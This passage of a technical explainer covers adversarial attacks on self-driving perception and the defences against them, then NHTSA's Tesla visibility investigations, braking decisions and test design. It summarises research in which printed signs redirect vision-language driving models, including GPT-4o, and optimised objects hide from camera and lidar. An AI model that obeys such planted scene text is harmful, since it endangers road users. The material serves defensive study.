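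In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two it worked every time, and both involved the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on unfamiliar networks. Laboratory tests also underestimated one of the attacks that always worked on that car, which had transferred to other networks in less than 20% of the original tests. Three runs in similar light cannot establish a precise rate for any one car, and the study tested driver-assistance functions, not robotaxis. It is still much stronger evidence about cars on sale than any of the attack papers.

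Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of the gap. They showed three of the cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. The cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign needs to work just once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it succeeds on 65% of drives. Accounting for memory lowered the success rates of some published hiding attacks from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network.

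### Projected images

In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University created false objects with light. They projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Tesla Model X on cruise control braked from 18 to 14 mph, even though its radar cannot have detected a solid body there. They also inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement on a roadside screen, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. According to Schneier, in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, showing an image for 0.42 seconds was enough to mislead the Tesla reliably, and an eighth of a second was enough for a Mobileye driver-warning device.

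These phantoms are ordinary pictures of a person or a sign, like those on the van and the billboard, so an attacker needs neither an optimised pattern nor any knowledge of the network. They also leave little evidence.

### An object that camera and lidar both miss

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* challenged the assumption that one sensor will catch what another misses. The researchers optimised the shape of small objects so that the camera and lidar networks in Baidu's Apollo driving software would both fail to detect them. They also tested a camera network from Autoware, another open-source system.

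| Test | Normal object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded street scenes with the object added digitally | Detected in all 100 | Cone missed in all 100, toy car in 91 to 97 |
| Real car, lidar only, 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Model road at about one-seventh scale, camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
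| Simulated drives at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 | 100 collisions in 100 |

The first test placed the objects 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. When the researchers varied the distance between 5 and 35 metres, the cone went undetected about 96% of the time if it had been optimised for many positions, and about 80% if it had not. They never tested a full-size object against both sensors on a moving car, and the software is now old. By May 2021 the researchers had told 31 companies about the problem, and 19 had said they were investigating, according to UC Irvine.

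The failure in these tests was in the network that decides whether a group of points is an object, not in the lidar. A solid cone still reflects laser pulses, and its points still stand above the road, so a geometric check for anything upright in the lane, like those used to find unknown debris, might have caught it. The researchers did not test such a check.

### Text that a driving model obeys

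Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can read text in a scene and reason about it. This can help at a road closure, but it also lets anyone with a printed sign feed text to the system that plans the car's movements. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a research driving system, with either GPT-4o or the smaller InternVL as its model. They then put printed signs in front of a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

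| Test | Model | No sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving images not used to design the sign | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |

The model that was better at reading text was easier to mislead. In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to go forward. Perception had worked, and the error came from letting a paper sign direct the car.

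*PhysPatch* (2025) used optimised patches instead of readable commands and changed 23% to 39% of answers to planning questions, depending on the model. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines scene text that makes a model reason for longer. At 30 m/s, each extra second of reasoning would add 30 metres to a car's stopping distance, even if the final answer were right.

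None of this shows that such signs would work on robotaxis now in service. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, gives the same caveat about CHAI. The models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A production car can also have a separate system that brakes for a pedestrian whatever the language model recommends.

### Adversarial training and input filters

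In adversarial training, software finds a change to each training example that worsens the network's answer, then trains the network to answer correctly for the altered version. Each step of this attack needs another pass through the network, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. If engineers use a weak attack to save computation, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

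In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, researchers trained the camera network using a two-step attack to save time, but adversarial objects still escaped detection 95% of the time. Adding finished adversarial objects to the training data worked better, reducing the attack's success rate for a bench from 100% to 69%.

Filtering the input was about as effective and needed no retraining. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours, cut the cone's success rate to 66% without reducing detection of normal cones. But those cones were 7 metres away, and median smoothing can erase small, distant debris just as denoising can. According to the paper, attackers can also defeat any of the tested filters by including it when they optimise the object.

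### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified patch defence covers every possible pattern within a stated limit, including patterns nobody has thought of. In one common design, the software classifies an image many times. Each time it uses only a narrow vertical strip and hides the rest, and the most frequent answer wins. If each strip is s pixels wide and a patch is at most m pixels wide, the patch can touch no more than m + s − 1 strips. At worst, every strip it touches moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The guarantee is therefore:

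*If the winning answer leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes, no single patch up to m pixels wide, whatever it shows and wherever it is in the image, can change the answer for that image.*

An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips, counting those that wrap around the edge. With strips 20 pixels wide and a patch up to 32 pixels wide, the patch can touch 51 strips, so the winner needs a lead of more than 102 votes to be certified. A result of 170 to 54 meets that threshold, but 150 to 74 falls short, even though the answer may well be right.

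The guarantee reduces accuracy, because a narrow strip shows little of an object, and in its simplest form it needs 224 classifications per image. It is also hard to apply to an approaching object. A sticker 30 cm wide covers about 22 pixels of the telephoto image at 100 metres and 110 pixels at 20 metres, so a guarantee for patches up to 32 pixels wide stops holding at about 69 metres unless the software first crops and rescales the sign. The guarantee does not cover larger patches, two patches or solid objects, so an attacker can use those instead.

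Another method, randomised smoothing, covers small changes spread over the whole image. The software adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of the image, classifies each one, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer's probability under the noise is at least p, with p above one half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The software estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

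With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the limit is 0.5. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* gives 0.5 as an example of what certificates covered in 2021, and calls extending them to physical objects an open problem. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of 0.5 alters each value by only a third of a grey level. Certifying it requires noise with a strength of 64 grey levels, which would hide debris with 2% contrast.

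### Checking across time, depth, context and sensors

Consistency checks leave the detector unchanged and test whether its output is plausible. The simplest check requires an object to stay visible for a minimum time. A half-second minimum for stop signs would reject the 0.42-second phantom, but at 30 m/s the car would react to a real sign 15 metres later. An attacker can respond by showing the phantom for longer, at a greater risk that people notice it. Tracking an object over time also helps distinguish the moon from a traffic light, because a traffic light doubles in apparent size when the car halves its distance to it, while the moon stays the same size.

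Depth measurements can expose the printed cyclist, because its whole body lies on the flat rear of the van. They can also expose the giant stop sign, because lidar would measure 80 metres where the camera's size estimate suggests 20. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how repeated black and white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle. With the two telephoto cameras described earlier, an object 90 metres away shifts by about 24 pixels between the images. If its stripes repeat every seven pixels and the software matches each stripe with the neighbouring stripe in the other image, the shift becomes 17 pixels and the object appears to be about 130 metres away. Railings and slatted trailers could cause the same error without an attacker. Lidar is a useful check on this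 error because it does not rely on matching patterns.

The Ben-Gurion researchers combined several cues in a defence called GhostBusters. Four small networks assess an object's light, surface, depth and context from the camera image alone, and a final stage combines their outputs. Schneier quotes a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. That is a strong result for the phantoms the researchers collected, and they also tested the defence against adversarial attacks. But if the check wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, the system misses someone the original detector had found.

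Using context to reject false signs has a similar drawback. Ignoring stop signs on billboards is fairly safe, but a rule that ignores stop signs in unusual places would also reject temporary signs at roadworks. An attacker can also get around such a rule by putting a false sign where a real one could stand.

Comparing sensors makes an attack harder, since a projected image has no solid body for lidar or radar to detect. But if the car brakes only when two sensors agree, it misses more real obstacles, as the fusion arithmetic shows. Attackers can also target more than one sensor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving perception, reviews physical attacks that remove objects from lidar data. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* suggests adding radar or sensors with different viewpoints, but warns that an object's shape can affect radar too.

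### Maps and the authority of a sign

A map can show that a stop sign is present when stickers have hidden it, and can cast doubt on one that appears in the middle of a block. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* says the feature uses GPS data as well as cameras. But maps become outdated, and they don't show lost cargo, temporary signs or road workers. A car that relies on the map over its cameras may drive past a new stop sign, but accepting every new sign would let an attacker fool the car by putting one up.

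Text signs raise the same question of authority. One simple defence is to accept only authenticated instructions, and another is to stop the model from reading text. Burbano and colleagues reject both for public roads. Road workers cannot authenticate a hand-held sign, and a car that cannot read the sign may drive into the roadworks.

Chang and colleagues measured this trade-off, mostly in image editing and household robot tasks. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions in one test, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Six existing defences likewise made models ignore genuine warnings. Chang and colleagues instead use one model to describe the visible instructions, another to judge whether they should override the user, and a third to plan. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful instructions and still none of the misleading ones.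 The weakest model, DeepSeek-VL, followed only 38% of the helpful ones. The extra models also add delay, and an attacker can design a sign to target the judging model.

### Does one kind of defence help with the other problem?

Checks of depth, size and position help with both accidental and deliberate misleading objects because they do not depend on intent. A depth check can reveal that a cyclist is a flat image, whether an advertiser printed it or an attacker projected it. A detected stop sign is suspect if the map shows none there, whether it appears on a billboard or in a projection. For a company with limited time, these checks probably offer the most protection per hour of work.

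Adversarial training and certificates help much less with objects that mislead by accident, because they are designed to keep the network's answer the same when someone alters the image. The network identified the sign on Weedman's billboard as a stop sign. A certificate would have guaranteed that no small patch could change that answer, but the car would still have braked.

Work on accidental cases also leaves attackers less to exploit, because phantoms closely resemble the pictures on vans and billboards. But examples collected from ordinary driving reveal little about how a system handles objects optimised to fool it. The networks that missed the optimised cone would have seemed fairly robust if they had been tested only on random deformations. Defences against deliberate attacks can also make ordinary driving worse. Waymo's cars have already failed to stay stopped for police hand signals,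 and software trained to distrust people who hold up signs at the roadside could make such failures more common.

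## Recognising degraded vision and choosing a response

Comparing frames or sensors can expose a misleading object only if the sensors have recorded something to compare. In glare, fog or dust, a camera may record almost nothing of the road ahead. The detector then returns an empty list of objects, just as it does on an empty road. A car therefore needs software that detects when the sensor data is no longer good enough (degradation detection) and a rule for what to do next.

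### Why a confident network gives no warning

A box detector scores only the objects it reports. If fog hides a stopped truck, the detector outputs no box, so there is no low score to act on. A segmentation network scores every pixel, but it can label a truck "road" with high confidence if fog has faded the truck to the same grey as the asphalt. It can make the same mistake with black tyre tread.

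Engineers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five networks give a dim shape in the lane "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That spread is a good reason to slow down. Uncertainty estimates work less well when an object is completely hidden than when it is partly visible. If fog hides the shape completely, all five networks may confidently predict "road", because they were trained on similar images.

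### How a car can tell that it sees poorly

Dirt or snow on a lens stays in the same pixels while the scene moves past. Software can measure how much each part of the image changes over a few seconds of driving and flag a possible blockage where nothing changes. Clear sky also hardly changes, so checking for blur helps too, because dirt on the lens is far out of focus. The movement check cannot work until the car moves.

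Other checks use statistics of the whole image. Glare increases the share of saturated pixels, and fog weakens the contrast of edges. Neither measure has a single correct threshold, because a snowy field has few edges even without fog, and the effect of saturated pixels depends on where they are. Glare that fills 1% of the image can hide the whole lane ahead, while a saturated sky may be harmless.

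Expected landmarks, such as lane markings, show how far the car can see. If the software normally detects the markings out to 100 metres but now loses them at 60, and a hill, worn paint or another vehicle doesn't explain the loss, visibility has probably dropped. Low-contrast debris disappears at a shorter distance than white paint. In fog with visibility V, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−3d/V) of its contrast, which is 5% at d = V. If the paint is just detectable at that distance, an object with a fifth of the paint's contrast is just detectable where e^(−3d/V) = 0.25, or d = 0.46V. A car that loses the markings at 60 metres should therefore detect such debris only within about 28 metres.

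Disagreement between sensors can also be a sign of degraded vision. A single vehicle that appears on radar but not on camera could be a false radar return. But if the camera normally detects 98% of the moving vehicles that radar detects, and has detected only 12 of the last 20, the camera has probably degraded. A camera-only car can compare its cameras with one another, which may reveal mud on one lens but not fog, which affects them all at once.

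Engineers can also train a classifier on labelled images of glare, fog and dust. Because bad visibility is uncommon, most of its alerts may be false even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose vision is badly degraded 1% of the time, and the classifier detects this in 95% of cases but raises a false alarm 5% of the time in good conditions. Only about 16% of its alerts would be correct, and a driver who gets five false alerts for every correct one may soon ignore them. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but some correct alerts would come later or not at all.

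### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA, and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

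NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla running FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and its purpose was to determine whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

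On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes and narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately. This focus suits a Level 2 system, because a car with poor vision in fog can still be reasonably safe if it warns an attentive driver early enough.

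In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weak claim, because a slightly earlier alert would count as an effect even if the car still crashed. The update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes.

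Nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often the system fails, because NHTSA has not published how far these cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it was also planning to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

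### "Radar Saves Us" and the July 2026 questions

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Several of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern the design choices that determine whether a warning comes in time:

- How long does the system take to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control?
- How far away can it detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare?
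- What confidence value triggers an alert?
- Why did Tesla change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?
- How often are the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker" right and wrong, and how many images of fog, glare and dust did Tesla use to train them?
- Did changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility also affect how often the system missed real hazards?

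The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted in response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). NHTSA now wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving. The document is not public. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its initial response confidential.

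Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. NHTSA's description makes this plausible, but the document's title doesn't show how many situations Tesla studied, what kind of radar it used or how many false alarms the radar caused. Electrek has firmer evidence of Musk's own view from private messages to its editor, in which he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made driving less safe. Electrek's summary, that Musk admitted radar plus vision was safer, omits the condition that the radar be high-resolution.

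Tesla's public claims are more optimistic than the investigation's findings. In its letter, NHTSA quotes Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each overstates the system's abilities. Tesla also says that its photon-counting update solves the glare problem. But in its manuals, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Tesla how it reconciled that instruction with its public statements.

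Tesla has since released version 15 of FSD. In its announcement, reproduced in enikos.gr's *«Καλύτερη και από το GTA 6»* (2026), the company promises better detection of standing water, "more natural speed handling" in bad weather and 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases. Tesla did not publish the figures behind the 25-fold claim, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement applies to fog or glare.

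Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October, and by early December NHTSA had not announced a recall or the investigation's closure.

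### Snow on the cameras

Another NHTSA investigation covered Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets a user bring the car across a car park while watching its camera images on a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 97 crashes, almost all with only minor damage. In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car hit a parked vehicle. The obstruction was visible on the phone both times, but neither user stopped the car.

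In January 2025, Tesla introduced a check for blocked cameras, and then updated it twice so that it would miss fewer cases of snow or condensation. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor, although it did not rule out a defect. The cause is much clearer here than in the FSD crashes, and the remedy addresses it directly, but NHTSA gives no figures for how often the improved check still fails. Blocked cameras are also harder to detect in a parked car, because the software cannot yet compare images from different positions.

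### How sure the car must be before it brakes

Even with clean cameras, the software is often unsure whether a faint patch ahead is an obstacle. It can still make a sensible choice by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the patch is a real obstacle, C_hit the cost of hitting it and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. The expected cost of continuing is p × C_hit, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is therefore the better choice if

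p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as unnecessary braking, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even when it is 99.8% sure that nothing is there. At exactly the threshold, the car brakes unnecessarily 1,000 times for each collision it prevents.

The ratio depends on the object and the traffic. For an empty cardboard box with a truck close behind, hitting the box might do as much harm as braking hard, which puts the threshold at 50%. The software therefore also needs an estimate of harm, like Waymo's damage score. If braking would prevent only a share s of the harm, C_hit in the formula becomes s × C_hit. With s = 0.6 and the original ratio, the threshold rises only to about 0.17%.

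The p in this formula must be a real probability, not a detector's raw score, so engineers have to compare scores with outcomes on recorded drives. This comparison is hard at such low probabilities, particularly in fog, where recordings are scarcer.

### What unnecessary braking costs

The main danger of braking unnecessarily is a rear-end collision. Suppose the car behind is travelling at the same speed, and its driver brakes just as hard but τ seconds later. If the car in front slows by Δv, the gap shrinks by Δv × τ. With a 1.5-second delay, a slowdown of 20 mph (about 9 m/s) shortens the gap by 13 metres. A full stop from 30 m/s shortens it by 45 metres, so a driver following 30 metres behind would crash.

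This difference may explain why NHTSA took a relatively mild view of "phantom braking" in Teslas. In 2022, the agency began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 cars. It closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, the same day as its letter about poor visibility, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers had complained that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds, but none reported that the car stopped completely or left its lane, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026).

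Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce phantom braking. NHTSA had about 300 complaints when it began investigating, and Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although owners may also have stopped reporting a familiar fault. Complaints had risen after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, which seems to contradict Musk's argument that removing radar reduced false alarms. But the rise also followed publicity about a phantom-braking recall that year, so the complaints can't show whether he was right.

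Tesla could have achieved the reduction with a better detector or with a higher threshold, which would also make the cars miss more real obstacles. Complaint totals cannot show which explanation is right, but the counts of misses and false alarms that NHTSA requested in July might.

### Adding up evidence over several frames

The software can become more certain by waiting for more frames. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p). Each new frame multiplies them:

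new odds = old odds × (probability of this result with an obstacle) / (probability of this result without one)

Suppose the odds that a faint patch is a harmful obstacle are 1 to 100,000. The detector reports an obstacle in 60% of frames if one is there, and in 20% if the patch is only tar or shadow. Each frame with a detection therefore triples the odds (0.6/0.2), and each frame without one halves them (0.4/0.8). If missing a harmful obstacle is treated as 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake once the odds exceed 1 to 1,000.

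| Consecutive detections | Odds of an obstacle | Brake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 100,000 | No |
| 3 | 27 to 100,000 | No |
| 4 | 81 to 100,000 | No |
| 5 | 243 to 100,000 | Yes |

At 25 frames per second, five frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres. If the detector misses the object in one of those frames, the car needs six frames instead of five.

This calculation works only if the errors in different frames are independent. They usually aren't, since a tar patch that looks like tyre tread in one frame will probably look like it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector reports the same 60% of obstacles and 20% of harmless patches in every frame, and never reports the rest. Five detections then provide no more evidence than one, so the true odds are still 3 to 100,000. Software that multiplies the odds five times gets a result 81 times too high and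 brakes for the tar.

Correlated errors can also make the software overestimate the probability that the road is clear. If the detector misses an object in five frames for the same reason, the software divides the odds that the object is there by 32 when it should only halve them.

Fog, glare or dirt can affect every frame, so software that combines evidence across frames can repeat the same error. Suppose fog reduces the detection rate for real obstacles from 60% to 5% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 4%. A frame without a detection should now multiply the odds that an obstacle is present by 0.95/0.96, which barely changes them. If the software still uses its clear-weather figures, each empty frame will halve the odds, and ten will reduce them by a factor of about 1,000, even though those frames provide almost no evidence. The software therefore has to use the visibility estimate in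 this calculation as well as show it to the driver.

A closer view can provide new evidence, because the object covers more pixels and its edges become clearer. Lidar or radar can too, if fog does not affect it in the same way as the camera. More frames from the same camera at nearly the same distance add much less.

### Matching speed to visibility

The car can also give itself more time by slowing down before it detects anything. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which it can stop within a detection range d:

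v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

For a range of 60 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the maximum speed at which the car can stop within its range is √(9 + 720) − 3, or 24 m/s (86 km/h). The car travels 12 metres before braking and 48 metres while braking. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the maximum speed is 20 m/s.

In the fog example, the car could detect lane markings at 60 metres but low-contrast debris only at 28 metres. To stop before reaching the debris, it would have to slow to 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). At 24 m/s, it would still be travelling at almost 20 m/s when it hit the debris, even with full braking.

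Slowing down takes distance too. A car that slows from 30 to 24 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs three seconds and 81 metres. If the software recognises a fog bank only after entering it, the car spends most of those 81 metres going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The delay NHTSA asked about, between an obscuring condition coming into view and the system recognising it, therefore also affects how fast the car is going when visibility drops.

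### Slowing, steering, driving over, handing over or stopping

Suppose the car detects a solid object 60 metres ahead on a dry road. The table compares four responses at two speeds, assuming that the software takes 0.5 seconds to react, that a hard swerve moves the car 3.5 metres sideways at 4 m/s², and that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over.

| Response | At 30 m/s | At 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|
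| Full braking | Hits the object at about 19 m/s | Stops just in time |
| Hard swerve | Needs 71 m, so it is too late | Needs 57 m |
| Handing over | Passes the object before the driver acts | Reaches the object as the driver acts |
| Driving over it | Full impact | 36% less impact energy |

Slowing down early improves the result of every later response. It is also the least disruptive precaution, so a car can slow slightly when the probability of danger is too low to justify hard braking. However, a car doing 56 km/h in fog becomes a hazard itself if the traffic behind is still doing 108 km/h.

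Steering around an object requires a clear view of the neighbouring lane, and fog that obscures the object may also hide a motorcycle there. In September 2026, Tesla introduced a feature that can take over from the driver and steer around a hazard when braking alone may not be enough. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026), it works only on highways at speeds below 85 mph, and only if the road isn't slippery and the car has detected no pedestrians or cyclists. These limits are sensible, but the last one offers less protection in poor visibility, when cameras may miss a pedestrian or cyclist.

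Driving over an object is the right choice for leaves, and often for a flat piece of rubber if the alternative is braking hard in front of a truck. It is a poor choice when the software cannot tell how tall or hard the object is. The metal ramp that damaged a Model Y in 2025 looked like roadkill to the passenger at first. Degraded vision removes the details that distinguish the two, so when the software cannot identify an object, it should raise its estimate of the harm from hitting it.

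Handing control to the driver works only if the alert comes early and the driver is ready. Suppose the system takes one second to recognise fog and half a second to sound an alert, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond. A car at 30 m/s then travels 120 metres before anyone brakes and needs 195 metres in total to stop. The car should therefore start slowing down before the driver responds.

Drivers may also take much longer than 2.5 seconds. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active. According to the article, drivers tend to become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving well. UA.News reports that version 15 of FSD monitors drivers less strictly in its faster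 driving profiles, which leave the least time to take over.

The car's display may not help the driver judge how well the cameras can see. Version 15 introduced Reality View, an AI-generated picture of the car from behind and above. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* reports that the picture lags about a second behind the real road, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres. A video generator can also produce a plausible road where the cameras recorded only glare, though it is unknown whether Reality View does this. A plain message such as "camera range 40 metres" would be easier to act on than a realistic picture.

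A driverless car cannot hand over to anyone on board, so it has to stop if it cannot find a safe speed. Slowing alone is not always enough: Waymo's car slowed for a flooded lane and then drove in. But stopping in the lane can also be dangerous. If visibility is 60 metres, a driver approaching at 30 m/s with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 120 metres to stop and would hit the stopped car at about 27 m/s. A car that is losing its vision should therefore pull onto the shoulder at low speed while its sensors can still detect it, and stop in the lane only if continuing would be more dangerous.

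## Testing robustness before and after deployment

How fast a self-driving car should drive in fog depends on how far away its sensors can detect debris, so engineers have to measure that distance. A track test measures it for the objects and weather on the track that day, but it is much less informative about objects nobody thought to test. Companies therefore also have to look for failures after release, including those that cause no crash.

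### A test plan for road debris

A useful plan varies the properties that decide whether each sensor can detect an object.

| Factor | Example settings | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5, 15, 30 and 60 cm high | Number of pixels and lidar points |
| Material | Rubber, wood, steel, cardboard | Lidar and radar returns |
| Colour match | Unlike the road, like the road, like the vehicle ahead | Camera contrast |
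| Light | Midday, low sun ahead, dusk, headlights only | Noise and saturation |
| Weather | Dry, wet road, rain, fog | Contrast, false returns and braking grip |
| Sensor dirt | Clean, thin film, partly covered | Degradation detection |
| Distance | One continuous approach from 200 m | When detection becomes reliable |

Leaving out distance, these settings give 2,304 combinations, and ten five-minute runs of each would take 1,920 hours. About 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once. Engineers can then add random combinations and extra runs near any failure. Covering every pair can still miss failures that depend on three or more conditions. The silver panel, for example, is hard to detect only when its colour, background and distance are all unfavourable, so known hard cases like this need their own runs.

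In each run, engineers should record:

- the distances at which the software first detected the object and first had a stable track
- any frames in which it lost the object again
- the category, size and harm rating it assigned
- when the car braked or steered, and how hard
- the gap left at the end, or the speed at impact

A benchmark counts a correct bounding box at 40 metres as a success, but a car travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road needs 90 metres to stop and would still hit the object at about 24 m/s. Average detection distance can also be misleading. If the average is 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 15 metres across runs, about a quarter of detections happen when the object is less than 90 metres away, too late for the car to stop.

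The test plan also needs runs with no obstacle and runs with harmless things such as tar patches, shadows and flat cardboard. Without these runs, a car that brakes for everything would get a perfect score.

### From wrong pixels to false alarms

Published results for unknown-object detectors are mostly pixel rates such as FPR95. If a method wrongly flags 0.07% of road pixels and the road fills 500,000 pixels of each image, it wrongly flags an average of 350 pixels per image (0.0007 × 500,000).

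If software discards groups smaller than 50 pixels, 350 wrong pixels in an image can produce anywhere from zero to seven false objects. Pixels scattered singly are all removed, while a single dark patch about 19 pixels across makes one false object. An average of 350 per image can also hide large differences between images, since 99 clean images and one with 35,000 wrong pixels give the same average.

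Tracking also changes the number of false objects. One false object per image at 25 frames per second is 90,000 false detections an hour. If these come from real tar patches that each stay in view for three seconds, they form 1,200 false tracks, or about 11 per kilometre at 30 m/s. If each detection appears in a different place for a single frame, a tracker that requires five detections in a row rejects nearly all of them. The planner then ignores false objects outside the car's path and those with a low harm rating.

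The same 0.07% could therefore come from a car that never brakes unnecessarily or from one that does so too often to be usable. To find out, engineers have to run the whole system on recorded drives and count unnecessary braking events per 1,000 kilometres.

A high pixel detection rate can also hide missed objects. A method that detects all 38,000 pixels of a large object but none of the 30 pixels of a strip of tyre tread still detects more than 99.9% of the anomalous pixels.

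### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a car stops for debris in all 300 independent test runs. If its failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p = 0.00994, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n when n is large.

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate is weak evidence that a fleet is safe. If the fleet's cars met dangerous debris 1,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean ten collisions or near misses daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

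The runs must also be independent for the limit to hold. Suppose the 300 runs took place on 30 days, ten a day, and the light on each day made all ten succeed or all ten fail. The engineers then have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If three of the runs took place on a wet road at night, the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% in those conditions.

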